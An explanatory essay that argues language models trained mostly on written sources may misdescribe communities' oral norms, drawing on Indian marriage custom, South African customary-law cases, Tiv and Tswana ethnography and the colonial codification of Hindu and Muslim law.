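# Written-source bias in AI training data and the loss of oral normative practice

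## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from written text. Many communities keep their rules about marriage, land, inheritance and respect in speech, memory and the way they settle disputes. Critics argue that a model asked about such a community will therefore tend to give the version of its rules that lawyers, priests, scholars and officials wrote down. Written-source bias is the gap between a community's norms and how existing texts describe them. The worry has a precedent in colonial India, where British courts relied on scriptures and digests (compilations of older rules, arranged by subject) to rule on custom.

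### One custom in two versions

In parts of southern India a woman may marry her mother's brother. The written law appears to forbid this, since *Section 3(g) in The Hindu Marriage Act, 1955*, on Indian Kanoon, includes uncle and niece in the "degrees of prohibited relationship". Families still marry relatives. *Sociodemographic Factors and Awareness of Consanguineous Marriages in Rural Northern Karnataka* cites a 2019–21 national survey in which marriages between relatives, probably mostly cousins, made up 28% of marriages in Tamil Nadu and 27% in Karnataka, compared with 11% in India as a whole. *Importance of Genetic Studies in Consanguineous Populations* gives an older figure for uncle-niece marriages alone of up to 20% of Hindu marriages in Karnataka.

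*Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) tested whether five models would follow the written rule or the local custom on a question about marriage. The prompt came from an imagined Hindu sociology student from the north who, on a trip to Tamil Nadu and Kerala, had seen an uncle marry his niece. The student believed this was "prohibited in Hinduism" and had to decide whether to report the marriage as a prohibited act. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered correctly, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Mixtral struggled. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and one question is weak evidence. The student's stated belief also pushes towards the wrong answer, though people who ask about an unfamiliar custom often do start from the written rule.

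The written sources also contain more than the best-known rule. In the Government of Telangana's published copy of the Act, the ban on marriage between close relatives does not apply where "the custom or usage governing each of them permits" the marriage. The *Baudhayana Dharmasutra*, a much older text that Bühler translated in 1882, lists marriage to a maternal uncle's daughter among the disputed practices of the south. So a model that repeats only the prohibition has kept the general rule and lost an exception that exists in writing. This is a different fault from having no written source to learn from, and perhaps an easier one to fix.

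### Norms and the two customary laws

A norm is a community's shared standard of what is acceptable, which people uphold by approval and sanction. Conduct is not a norm merely because it is common. *Custom Versus Customary Law* (Osman, 2024) reviews the legal theories on this point. Several require what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart described as a critical reflective attitude, meaning that members believe others should follow the conduct and criticise those who depart from it. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for tests of AI, between what people typically do, which is all that a survey of marriages measures, and what they should or must not do.

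In oral normative practice, people teach, apply, argue over and change norms through speech and conduct, without an authoritative text. Griffiths (2017), in *Broadening the Legal Academy, the Study of Customary Law*, describes an example from Molepolole, a large village in Botswana. In the chief's court, a complainant states a claim and answers questions from the presiding officer and any community member present. The other party does the same. Then everyone may offer an opinion on how to deal with the matter, and the presiding officer decides. Lawyers may not appear. A codified statement, by contrast, is a norm written down as a general rule in a statute, scripture, digest, textbook or official record.

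Scholars of African law distinguish between two versions of custom. In *Customary Law in Common Law Systems*, Woodman (2001) distinguished "lawyers' customary law", the norms that state courts enforce as custom, from "people's" or "practised" customary law, the norms that people observe in their own dealings. Today the two are usually called official and living customary law. Osman defines official customary law as the codified, static version in legislation, judgments, commissions of inquiry, academic writing and textbooks, and living customary law as the unwritten version that people actually practise. Woodman later used the newer term too, referring to "living customary laws" in *Legal pluralism in Africa* (2011).

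Woodman argued that customary law as state courts apply it differs from customary law as people practise it mainly because a norm that people enforce among themselves inevitably changes when a court adopts it and enforces it by the court's own means. Judges' mistakes were, in his view, a lesser reason. If this is right, careful recording will narrow the gap but not close it. Woodman also rejected the extreme view that all customary law is a colonial invention, since fieldwork keeps finding bodies of custom that no state created, and which a written account can therefore misrepresent.

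The outcome of *Tsambo v Sengadi* (2020), a case in South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, depended on the difference. In February 2016 two families agreed on lobola, the payment from a groom's side to a bride's. The same day, the groom's aunts dressed the bride in wedding clothes, presented her to those present as his wife and welcomed her to the family. When the groom died in 2018, his father denied that a marriage existed, because nobody had formally handed the bride over to the groom's family, slaughtered a lamb or goat, or cleansed the couple with its bile. Although the father could cite an earlier judgment, the court upheld the marriage, reasoning that customs change with the society that practises them and that courts must give effect to living customary law.

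The widow's side also relied on a written source, a textbook recording that among Sotho-Tswana people a bride usually does not leave with the groom's party on the day of the lobola agreement. The handing over, meanwhile, still has a basis in practice. Kruuse and Mwambene (2023), in *Recognising form through function in the context of integrating the bride requirement*, find ample evidence that most communities still think it important to integrate the bride into her new family, though they argue that the ritual for doing so varies. Other academics accuse the court of ignoring actual custom. If a chatbot answered "the bride must be handed over", its answer would be a defensible summary of the norm but a poor guide to whether this couple was married.

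Some scholars distrust the distinction between living and official customary law. Osman reports the legal scholar Diala's objection that "living customary law" is an academic construct that litigants do not invoke, and that every judgment becomes official customary law once a court delivers it, however closely it follows present practice. Official sources can record living practice, though recording it may alter the law. The two terms are best treated as ends of a range, and each text's place on that range has to be argued separately.

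### From text to answer

A training corpus is the text from which a language model learns, mostly books, articles, websites and, sometimes, transcribed speech. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in this text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. This procedure does not check whether a sentence about a community is true of that community. Wording that recurs across many documents has a stronger effect on the model.

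Preference tuning comes afterwards. People or other models compare or score answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. This training reflects the raters' idea of a good answer, and the raters may never have met anyone who lives by the custom in question.

Retrieval lets a model use texts that were never in its training corpus. While the model is answering, the system searches the web or a database and gives the model what it finds. This helps only if someone has written the relevant information down and the operator trusts the source. *Holes in the web*, a 2025 Aeon essay by Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies responsible AI at Cornell University, describes a chatbot for more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa. It bases its advice mostly on databases from governments and development organisations, recognised sources that are easier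 to defend if something goes wrong. A senior leader of the project told Dennison that the chatbot leaves out local practices that might well work, because the research literature does not document them.

To answer a question about custom soundly, a model must first identify whose custom the user means. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume? (2026)* finds that chatbots infer the user's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and that this inference can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. A question in English about "Hindu marriage" gives few clues that the user means the custom in Mysore.

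### The argument, premise by premise

With those terms in hand, the argument about written-source bias comes to five premises.

1. Writing records a community's norms selectively.
2. Training corpora select again from what writing has recorded.
3. Training reproduces the resulting skew, or strengthens it.
4. People and institutions rely on the answers.
5. The answers then misdescribe the community's practice, or the practice changes to match them.

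All five are factual claims, and some are better supported than others. The best supported is that writing is selective. When Griffiths consulted the transcripts of the Molepolole courts, she found the parties' answers but not the questions put to them. This is a serious omission because the questions expressed much of the norm. By sitting in on hearings, she saw that a wife had to show she had been a "good" wife before she could begin to claim marital property, a test that husbands never faced.

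Corpus builders select from whatever survives that stage. A transcript in a village office can't reach a model until somebody digitises it and puts it where web crawlers can collect it. The Tsambo judgment, by contrast, is on the court's website, and it describes in detail what two families did one afternoon. Lawsuits do bring living practice into the written record, but they bring the contested part, in the terms that litigants found useful, and leave out the many weddings that nobody disputed.

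Advocates of the premise about training are usually not careful enough with it. A skewed corpus makes a skewed model likely but not certain, because anthropologists, novelists and newspapers also write about custom, and a model that has learned from them may recover what the statute omits. GPT-4o evidently learned about the southern marriage custom from some source. Only measurement can show whether training merely preserves the skew or increases it.

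There is some direct evidence that people rely on chatbots for guidance. Dennison's Aeon essay cites a large study of ChatGPT use in which around half of the queries sought practical guidance or information. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice (2026)* reports that lay people struggle to verify legal information from chatbots, and often either do not check it or ask another chatbot. Professionals make mistakes too. DW's *South African lawyers call for rules for AI use in court* (2025) describes a legal team before the High Court in Pietermaritzburg whose AI tool had made up cases. None of these sources counts questions about custom, but the demand is easy to imagine. In GroundUp's *Are we still married if my partner collected lobola after we separated?*, a reader asks a newspaper's advice column the sort of question that others will type into a chatbot, and is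 told there is "a lot of confusion around this issue".

The last premise combines two outcomes, the misdescription of a practice and a change in the practice, that need different evidence. A practice is misdescribed once a model gives a wrong account of it and somebody believes that account. The practice changes only if families, elders or judges act on the account and keep doing so until others treat it as the rule. Tests of chatbots can establish misdescription, but only years of observation in the community could show that the practice has changed.

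Even if every premise is true, concluding that something is wrong also requires a premise about value, such as that a community has a claim to an accurate description of itself, or that a norm's standing should depend on the people who live by it rather than on whoever wrote it down. A person could accept all the facts and still welcome the outcome. For example, a wife in Molepolole with a claim to marital property might be glad of a chatbot that described only a statute treating husbands and wives alike.

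### Missing languages, missing speech, misdescribed norms

Dennison's essay is the broadest statement of the general worry. It opens with a family quarrel. Dennison's father put off surgery for a tumour on his tongue and secretly took a traditional healer's herbal mixture. The tumour disappeared, but Dennison still does not know whether the herbs did it. Dennison then argues that models inherit the web's tilt towards English and towards Western, institutional knowledge, and so push aside oral traditions, embodied skills and low-resource languages. A language is low-resource if it has little digital data for training, however many people speak it. Dennison traces the root cause to older structures of power, which had already marginalised this knowledge, and argues that AI speeds the process up.

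Most of Dennison's examples concern knowledge of the physical world, such as building materials made from local plants. Whether a herbal remedy works does not depend on what people think of it, but a norm exists only because people hold one another to it, so an argument about herbal knowledge does not automatically apply to norms. The example closest to a norm is the Neerugantis, a community that managed Bengaluru's lakes for centuries and made sure water was shared fairly. Their idea of a fair share is the kind of knowledge that elders can explain but no database contains.

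Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and the historian Ada Palmer make a narrower case in Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, published in 2026. They argue that models learn from writing and from scripted film and television, with minimal access to unscripted conversation, which is the vast majority of speech. Their main fear concerns style and habits of thought, since people who read and talk to models may take on a narrower vocabulary and a more confident tone. They also use Cicero to show how a lopsided record misleads. He wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". They add that online quarrels leave a permanent written trace while spoken reconciliations vanish. This matters for the study of norms because a community that settles disputes by talking shows much of what its norms are in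 how people reconcile.

Writers on the subject often treat three complaints as one: that a language is missing from the data, that speech is missing, and that models misdescribe a community's norms. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture? (2026)* moves from training data dominated by English to the oral character of Igbo knowledge, and then to answers that map fluent Igbo onto Western norms, treating them all as parts of one harm. The three problems may well occur together, but each can also occur alone.

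The gap between languages is the easiest to see. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but, according to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe (2025)*, minimal representation on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large digital presence. Yet even the training data for English, the best-supplied language, lacks the unscripted talk that Schneier and Palmer have in mind. Speech can be collected. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation (2026)*, for example, describes software that turns audio recordings from rural Karnataka into searchable text. Whether such recordings convey a village's norms depends on who spoke and what they spoke about.

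A model can also answer questions about a norm correctly in English but do worse in the language of the people who hold it. Gali and colleagues tested three models on 65 multiple-choice questions about Yorùbá norms. GPT-5 answered 98% correctly in English and 89% in Yorùbá, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86% to 52%. The English scores are evidence against the blanket claim that models lack knowledge of African norms. But the questions covered settled rules, such as a junior's duty to greet an elder first, and local experts had fixed one right answer to each beforehand. This kind of test doesn't work where families disagree about what custom requires, as the Tsambos and Sengadis did, because there is no agreed answer to score against.

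Prompting a model in the local language does not reliably bring its output closer to local tradition either. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, compared models' output with authentic texts from three Indian traditions and found that it matched them less closely when the prompts were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali than when they were in English, by as much as 27 percentage points for the Rajasthani and Bengali material. The study measured the similarity of stories and poems, which is only indirect evidence about norms, and the texts used for comparison were themselves written.

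## What writing leaves out of an oral custom

Somebody has to write a custom down before it can reach a training corpus. The writer has a particular reader in mind and has heard only some of the cases. British officials in Nigeria discovered that even a faithful record can mislead, because it stays the same while the custom changes.

### The Tiv genealogies

The Tiv, a people of central Nigeria, trace their descent back about twelve generations to a single founding ancestor. Early British administrators noticed that people in court constantly used these genealogies to argue about what one man owed another. They wrote the genealogies down so that later officials could consult them when judging cases. Forty years later, the anthropologists Laura and Paul Bohannan found officials still using the written genealogies and the Tiv insisting that these were wrong. The officials could not accept that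 people without writing knew the past better than the literate officials who had come before them.

In *The Consequences of Literacy*, Goody and Watt (1963) used Laura Bohannan's 1952 description of the dispute to support a general theory of how societies without writing remember. On their account, neither side understood what had happened. A Tiv genealogy explains how living groups relate to one another. Every generation adds names, but the population may not grow to match, so people forget ancestors who no longer mark a useful division. Groups also migrate, split and merge, and the genealogy has to change too. With no old list to check against, the Tiv saw no contradiction between what they said now and what they had said fifty years before. Goody and Watt called this kind of memory homeostatic, by analogy with a body that keeps itself in a steady state.

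Their second example is better supported because it compares two recorded versions of the same story. In Gonja, a state in northern Ghana, several divisions took turns providing the ruler. Around 1900, people said that the founder, Jakpa, had seven sons, one for each division. Two of the divisions later disappeared, and sixty years after the first version was recorded, people said that Jakpa had five sons.

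The Tiv case has another possible explanation. Litigants cited genealogies to win their cases, so an official who wrote one down may have recorded a version that the other side would have disputed that same day. Either way, even if the written genealogy was more accurate as history, it was a poor guide to what people owed one another in 1950.

### Rules that people seldom state

Most norms, unlike genealogies, do not even look like a list. Comaroff and Roberts (1981) found this in *Rules and Processes*, their study of disputes among the Tswana of Botswana and South Africa. The Tswana call their norms *mekgwa le melao*, a phrase that covers everything from good manners to orders that a chief enforces. Some are precise, such as the rule that the youngest son inherits his mother's homestead, while others are broad, such as the principle that relatives in the male line should live in harmony.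 Comaroff and Roberts describe these norms as a loose repertoire from which people draw in argument. Apart from a small core, a norm has no settled weight until someone invokes it against another norm in a particular dispute.

In 1969, for example, a chief's court at Mafikeng heard a complaint against a headman who had asked for a gift in return for allocating land. No existing rule covered this. The headman argued that people customarily gave tribute to headmen, and the complainant argued that every citizen was entitled to land without charge. The chief fined the headman, reasoning that selling land in this way did not serve the people. A later written rule that "headmen may not take gifts for land" would record the result correctly but leave out that the headman had an arguable case and the principle on which he lost.

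Tswana disputants rarely state a rule. They describe what happened, in an order that makes the relevant norm obvious to listeners, or they ask whether some act was proper. Explicit statements of custom come mostly from senior men and from the headman or chief hearing the case, who phrase them in a formal style full of metaphor. A researcher or program that searched a transcript for sentences stating norms would therefore collect mainly the words of senior men.

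The quarrel over Mmatlhong's field illustrates what such a search would miss. Mogorosi had paid an ox for a plot that nobody could remember anyone cultivating, and stopped his relative Leoke and Leoke's children from cutting trees there. Before the ward headman, the two men talked about bark, a wandering billy goat and the insults they had exchanged about each other's parents. Leoke came close to stating a rule only once, when he said that he would have understood the ban if the field had already been ploughed. The headman dealt with the insults first and sentenced Leoke to four strokes and Mogorosi to two. Only then did he hear the evidence of Mmatlhong, who had sold the land. A clerk who filed the case under "land" would have left out the insults, which were half of the case.

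Writing also encourages distinctions that speakers do not need. Earlier European authors reported that *melao* were laws made by a chief and *mekgwa* were ancient customs. Comaroff and Roberts found that Tswana made this distinction only when a fieldworker pressed them for definitions, and that their courts never relied on it. *The list, the diagram and the syllogism* describes more generally how writing raises questions that people seldom have to settle in conversation, such as whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable.

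### Four routes into text

Oral norms reach text mainly through outsiders' ethnography, court records, official codes and the writing of community members themselves.

Ethnographers choose which peoples to study and which cases to keep. According to the anthropologist Meyer Fortes, early research in Ghana concentrated on the Akan peoples mainly because they were the first to feel Western influence. In *Justice and Judgment among the Tiv*, Bohannan (1957) based his account of marriage disputes on 54 cases and explained how he had collected them. He suspected that he had left out many disputes between husbands and their wives' guardians because he found them dull. He had too many cases brought by women because he had told his clerks to look out for them. He also lived next door to a chief for about eighteen months and discussed interesting cases with him in the evenings, which must have given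 the chief's view extra weight.

Bohannan arranged the marriage cases under numbered rules but warned that the arrangement was his own. He argued that Tiv judges decided from their knowledge of marriage and family life and had no separate body of law. This warning is easily lost, because a sentence such as "a guardian can be called before the court if his married ward commits adultery" makes sense by itself, and anyone can copy it without the pages that explain its status. The written account may also gain an authority its author never sought. According to the *Goody Lecture 2019*, many Dagara people in Ghana believed that the anthropologist Jack Goody, who co-authored the theory about memory, had joined their secret Bagre society, although he had written clearly that he had not.

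Court records have the advantage of being made at the time. In the Tiv courts that Bohannan attended, scribes kept separate registers for civil and criminal cases. The government had taken this division from European law, and it had no place in Tiv thinking. The entries were short. According to one from 1946, Achii lived with a woman for seven years without paying bridewealth, the payment a husband owes to his wife's guardian. The guardian took her back and gave her to another man, and the court ruled that Achii had lost her.

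In two cases that Bohannan reported more fully, the husband had paid no bridewealth and kept his wife, although a reader of the entry on Achii would naturally conclude that such a man has no claim to her. Kunda had given his wife's parents presents, and the judges took these as a sign that he meant to pay. Dagba had also given presents, and the judges asked the woman whether she wanted to stay with him. She looked at Dagba, took sixpence from him and silently handed it to the scribe to register the marriage. Her brother then demanded £18, and Dagba offered £5. A judge asked Dagba whether his bicycle was better than a wife, and he agreed to sell it and pay £10. The entry on Achii does not record whether he had given presents or whether anyone consulted the woman.

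The rule about bridewealth was also fairly recent. In 1927 the government abolished the Tiv system of exchanging women in marriage, partly because, according to files from the time, British officers found it too complicated to understand. A register from 1946 records as Tiv custom a practice that had taken its current form less than twenty years earlier.

Many disputes never appeared in a court register. When one young husband died, his kinsmen asked for their bridewealth back, and the parties and their go-between gave figures of £4, £8, £9 10s. and £10 17s. An elder settled the matter at £9 10s. in front of witnesses, and the court served only as a threat. Even when a case came to court, the judges might leave the remedy to the parties. They told one husband who had insulted his father-in-law to present a peace offering properly at the older man's home, but refused to fix the amount. His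 behaviour there mattered as much as the offering, and registers had no column for it.

Official codes create a different problem by turning things people say into duties that a court can enforce. The Kgatla, a Tswana group, held that a man should distribute most of his property while alive, and that his eldest son must have the larger part of the rest in order to "look after" the wider family. Taken literally, these norms conflict, because the son might inherit only two or three cattle, too few to support them. Comaroff and Roberts learned from disputes that "look after" meant keeping the family united, not necessarily supporting it. A code that listed both norms would seem contradictory, or would give relatives a claim to support that nobody had intended.

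The norm changed in the 1960s, when a new Kgatla chief, Linchwe II, began to divide the remainder equally among the children, on the grounds that eldest sons had taken to consuming the cattle themselves. Many of his people replied that his rulings would cause the neglect that he claimed already existed. Courts came to apply the new norm regularly, but some people still objected to it. A code written before his rulings would be out of date, and a later one would probably omit the disagreement. Codes can also preserve rules that people never followed. In 1969 an unpopular Tswana chief, Kebalepile, proclaimed three new laws. Nobody carried them out, and by 1975 people denied that he had ever made them. A government gazette would have preserved all three laws. Colonial governments nevertheless commissioned digests and surveys of custom for their courts.

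Accounts written by members of a community rather than outsiders are still selective. Akiga Sai, a Tiv author, wrote a history of his people in their own language, which Rupert East translated and published in 1939 as *Akiga's Story*. Dorward (1974), in *Ethnography and Administration*, complained that East had rearranged extracts and imposed his own historical interpretation on them. East had firm ideas about what made a Tiv voice authentic. Bergsma, in his *Prologue* to Akiga's history, quotes East's prediction that later African authors would have "the advantage, or disadvantage, of a modern education". Local historians also have their own purposes. The foreword to Makar's *The History of Political Change Among The Tiv* expresses suspicion that earlier authors served interests other than celebrating Tiv greatness, and seems to treat celebration as the proper aim.

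Online, people can publish without an editor like East, but they still need literacy, an internet connection and a reason to write. That reason is often a problem, as it was for the GroundUp reader who was unsure whether she was still married. Someone explaining a wedding to strangers will also tend to give the general rule and leave out the exceptions that relatives at the wedding all know. These are inferences from how people usually write, not measurements.

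### What goes without saying

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme measured a related distortion. They called it reporting bias, the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. Their software worked out from a large collection of text which body parts people can have. It drew that conclusion about eyes nearly a million times, but about the spleen fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words from the web, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time".

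Speakers tend to leave out what they expect listeners to know already, and they prefer to talk about what is interesting. Both tendencies affect what people write about norms. A wedding guest has little reason to write that the groom's family greeted the bride's elders, but may well write about it if the family failed to greet them.

That example also shows that writing does not leave out such norms entirely. A reader can infer from a complaint such as "he left without greeting her father" that he should have greeted him. Gordon and Van Durme recommended looking for knowledge in sentences like this, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which shows that the speaker expected it to break. Gossip and grievances may therefore be better evidence of norms than formal descriptions. The norms most likely to go unrecorded are those that nobody breaks and those whose breaches people settle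 privately.

Large models can undo some of this bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models exaggerated reporting bias, but its results suggested that much larger ones, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, could overcome certain kinds of it. A review of the evidence in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models overcame the bias to some extent but still reflected biases in their corpus. Their successors are far more capable and can make better use of indirect traces, such as those that the colour of a banana leaves in a great many English texts, but a village's rule about who speaks first at a hearing may have left no traces at all.

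### Objections to the contrast between speech and writing

Oral traditions, like written ones, can be rigid and controlled by elites, and they can exclude most of the people whose lives they govern. Brahmin teachers have passed down the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, by ear for about three thousand years. They use patterns of repetition that protect every syllable, and for much of that time they kept the texts from women and lower castes. *The Art of Mythical Composition and Narration* describes how oral cultures in West Africa have relied on secret societies to keep the authoritative versions of sacred compositions.

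Human Rights Columbia's *Memory in Oral Tradition* reports that Goody compared recordings of the Bagre myth, which a secret society in northern Ghana recites, and found that the versions varied. He concluded that word-for-word memory is the exception in oral cultures and more typical of societies with writing. His finding is compatible with elite control, since a small group can have the sole right to tell a story and still tell it differently each time.

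People also idealise events when they recall them. Bohannan found it useless to ask the Tiv about a case even a few weeks after the hearing. The judges had forgotten the details, each litigant had distorted the evidence again, and everyone's account had moved closer to what ought to have happened. He therefore relied on notes that he and his clerks took during the hearings, which recorded the details of what was said and done more reliably than the community remembered them.

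Other critics reject the idea of two kinds of society altogether. The anthropologist Brian Street argued in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984) that writing has no fixed effects of its own, because its effects depend on who controls it and what people use it for. Ruth Finnegan, a scholar of African oral literature, held that speech and writing mix in most societies. Even Goody, in a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, wrote that writing adds to speech without replacing it. Practice in the Tiv courts supports the critics. In one dispute over a goat, the judges argued aloud, then had the scribe write their decision on the back of the owner's receipt.

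Custom can be lost in writing even if speech and writing are not sharply divided, because a text keeps one version, made for one purpose, and can circulate without the people who would have corrected it. The Tiv could at least tell the officials that the written genealogies were wrong. How much is lost also depends on the kind of text. Finnegan's *Oral Literature in Africa* compares two versions of a tale about why birds of prey carry off chickens to show how much they differ in tone. A plot summary would make them look the same, but a full transcript preserves much of the difference. The transcript of the hearing about Mmatlhong's field, which includes the insults, likewise preserves far more of the custom than a rule about land would. Full transcripts like this take years of fieldwork to produce, much longer than the afternoon an official might need to draft a rule.

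## How colonial courts put texts in the place of custom

British judges in eighteenth-century Bengal needed rules sooner than they could have gathered them through fieldwork. The East India Company, a London trading company, gained the right to collect Bengal's revenues in 1765 and soon had to judge disputes among Bengal's people as well. Its officials struggled to read the local records and had not grown up with the customs. Over the next century, their courts relied on scriptures, then on English digests of scriptures, and finally on their own earlier judgments.

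### The plan of 1772

On 21 August 1772 the Bengal government adopted a plan for the administration of justice drawn up by its governor, Warren Hastings. Rosane Rocher, in *The creation of Anglo-Hindu law* (2012), dates the start of Anglo-Hindu law, which British courts applied to Hindus, to that day. The historian Kiran Kumbhar quotes the plan's best-known clause in a column for The Wire. The clause required courts to always follow the Koran for Muslims and the "Shaster" for Hindus in suits about inheritance, marriage, caste and other religious usages. The British used "Shaster" to mean the dharmashastra, Sanskrit treatises on religious, legal and social duty.

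Hastings wanted to keep English law out of India. Many of his contemporaries believed that India had known only the will of despots, and some concluded that Parliament should therefore introduce English law. Cohn recounts in *Law and the Colonial State in India* (1989) that Hastings assured the Lord Chief Justice that Hindus had written laws, unchanged since remote antiquity, and that Brahmins, the priestly and scholarly caste, knew them. Unwritten custom was of little use to this argument. Robert Orme, who accepted the theory of despotism, had paid more attention to custom, writing that every province had fifty Hindu sects, each with different observances.

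Rosane Rocher adds that the Company was being prudent. Its hold on its territory was weak, and imposing foreign law on family life might have provoked unrest.

The plan did not restore an older practice. Davis, in *Law and "Law Books" in the Hindu Tradition* (2008), argues that before British rule people settled disputes mainly by local customary law, known as *acara*. Scholars studied the dharmashastra, which shaped how educated men reasoned about law, but courts rarely took rules directly from it. The treatises drew most of their own rules from custom. A sacred text in theory outranked a custom that conflicted with it, but Davis thinks the two dealt with such different matters that they rarely conflicted.

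Writers on dharma also accepted that regions, castes and families had their own laws, though in theory they gave weight only to the customs of people educated in the Vedas. They wrote little about forest and hill peoples or the castes that Hindus treated as untouchable. Under the 1772 plan, a judge who classed such people as Hindus would still apply these writers' texts to them.

In the new civil courts, a British official called the collector, who also gathered the taxes, established the facts from witnesses and documents. A pandit (a Brahmin scholar) or a maulavi (a Muslim scholar) then stated the law. Villagers could testify about what had happened but, unlike people at a hearing in Molepolole, they had no say in how to deal with it.

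### From Sanskrit to English

Hastings commissioned a digest of Hindu law so that British judges could read the rules themselves. Eleven pandits compiled it in Calcutta from May 1773 to February 1775 and called it the *Vivadarnavasetu*, "bridge across the sea of litigation". Some accounts put the number of pandits at ten, but Halhed printed eleven names in *A Code of Gentoo Laws* (1776), and a library record of the *Code*, which follows an 1891 catalogue of Sanskrit manuscripts, lists the same men.

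The pandits picked sentences from about twenty treatises, including the one that Hindus attribute to the sage Manu. No European in Calcutta could read Sanskrit, so a Bengali Muslim translator discussed each passage in Bengali with one of the pandits and wrote a Persian version. Nathaniel Halhed, a young Company servant, then translated the Persian into English.

Halhed claims in his preface that the compilers neither added to the ancient text nor removed anything from it. He acknowledges that most people did not know the language of the originals. He still promises readers "a precise idea" of Hindu customs and manners, though nobody had asked those people what they did.

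The *Code* favoured Brahmins, the caste of the men who compiled it. It opens with a creation story in which Brahmins come from the creator's mouth and so rank highest, while Shudras, the lowest of the four main castes, come from the feet and must serve the others. One section sets out the punishment for a Shudra who reads the Vedas. The chapter on women, which *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* quotes, requires a husband to keep his wife in subjection day and night. Halhed apologised for that chapter by saying that its Brahmin compilers "were men far advanced in years".

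Historians disagree about how much the pandits controlled the result. According to Kumbhar, the historian Nandini Bhattacharyya-Panda sees them as "paid informants" who did not always understand the questions. J. D. M. Derrett, a leading historian of Hindu law, argued from the order of the chapters, which matched no usual treatise, that the pandits worked from a list of topics Hastings had supplied. But Hastings's own covering letter says that he wanted to drop or amend some passages before publication, and that the pandits refused because their scriptures sanctioned those passages.

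According to Cohn, Rosane Rocher concluded from a study of Halhed's career that the Sanskrit original was a traditional digest with extensive commentary. She thought Derrett had misjudged it because he relied on the English version. If so, much of the distortion came from translation. The list of topics could still have been commissioned, because the pandits could have answered Hastings's questions in a form they already knew.

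The *Code* may not have affected many cases, and later texts had more influence. Cohn writes that the Company's courts used the *Code* until the early nineteenth century, but that it mattered more to European scholars curious about Hindus. Kumbhar cites the scholar Garland Cannon, who held that it never had authority. The *Code* clearly shows how officials turned scripture into a rulebook, but it is weaker evidence that the rulebook displaced custom.

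### Jones, Colebrooke and the search for a pure text

William Jones, a judge and linguist who reached Calcutta in 1783, expected a translation "in the third degree from the original" to be full of errors. He also distrusted the pandits, who he thought could invent Hindu law when they could not find it ready-made. He learned Sanskrit to check on them, and by 1786 he was reading the texts himself to choose between their opinions. His English translation of Manu, published in 1794, gave judges who could not read Sanskrit an ancient authority to quote.

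According to Davis, a written rule in the older tradition carried little authority unless a respected scholar vouched for it. Jones wanted the text to carry authority without the scholar. As Cohn reconstructs his reasoning, Jones applied a double standard: he thought judges adapted English common law as manners changed, but believed Hindu usages had been fixed since time immemorial. So when two pandits disagreed, he suspected ignorance or corruption and did not consider that both might be describing real practice in different places.

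In 1788 Jones proposed a larger digest to the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, and compared the project to the emperor Justinian's codification of Roman law. Under his plan, two pandits and two maulavis, each paid 200 rupees a month, would collect texts under headings Jones chose. The Sanskrit compilation had nine sections, according to the Pandit Project's entry on the *Vivādabhaṅgārṇava*. Jones died in 1794. Henry Thomas Colebrooke, a Company official and a better Sanskrit scholar than Jones, translated only the sections on contract and succession for the courts, and his *Digest* appeared in 1798.

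Cohn explains that although Colebrooke himself described Hindu law as a system of religious and civil duties, the British removed rituals, ethics, philosophy and even rules of evidence to isolate rules of contract and succession. This suited a government that depended on land revenue and wanted to know who owned the land. It also removed much of the reasoning a judge might have used to decide when a rule did not apply.

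Colebrooke explained the contradictions between texts by dividing Hindu law into regional schools. The main division was based on a real disagreement between two commentators of about the twelfth century. Under the *Mitakshara*, a son becomes co-owner of the family estate at birth. Under the *Dayabhaga*, associated with Bengal, his rights begin only when the previous owner dies or becomes incapable.

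Colebrooke went further and divided the *Mitakshara* school into four, which matched the four schools of Sunni Muslim law. The Sanskrit scholar Ludo Rocher, whom Cohn cites, argued that the idea of schools was foreign to Hindu law and that Colebrooke had mistaken scholarly commentaries for the law in force. Once judges accepted the scheme, they could choose a text based on a litigant's region without finding out what customs people there followed.

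Southern India was poorly represented in this system. *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* lists the texts used to train court pandits at the Sanskrit colleges in Benares and Calcutta, and for most of the nineteenth century none came from the south. One eighteenth-century treatise on adoption mentioned Malabar, on the south-west coast, only to remark on the "strange customs of the wicked people" there, where a man's heir was his sister's son.

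British demand also produced new texts. The *Malayala Vyavahara Mala* was written, almost certainly in the late eighteenth century, because the British needed a usable lawbook for Malabar. A district judge rediscovered it in 1877, and it became the basis of a digest of south Indian law, so a work composed for colonial courts came to be used as evidence of long-standing southern law.

### Muslim law and the *Hedaya*

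Anglo-Muhammadan law, the version of Islamic law that British courts applied to Muslims, developed in a similar way. Maulavis (Muslim scholars) chose the *Hedaya*, a guide to the Hanafi school of Sunni law by the jurist Burhan al-Din al-Marghinani. Translators put it into Persian, and Charles Hamilton translated the Persian version into English in 1791. *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* describes how the preference for written documents over oral testimony raised the standing of the Koran and the recorded sayings of the Prophet. Interpretation and the consensus of jurists, which had allowed scholars to fit the law to circumstances, lost influence.

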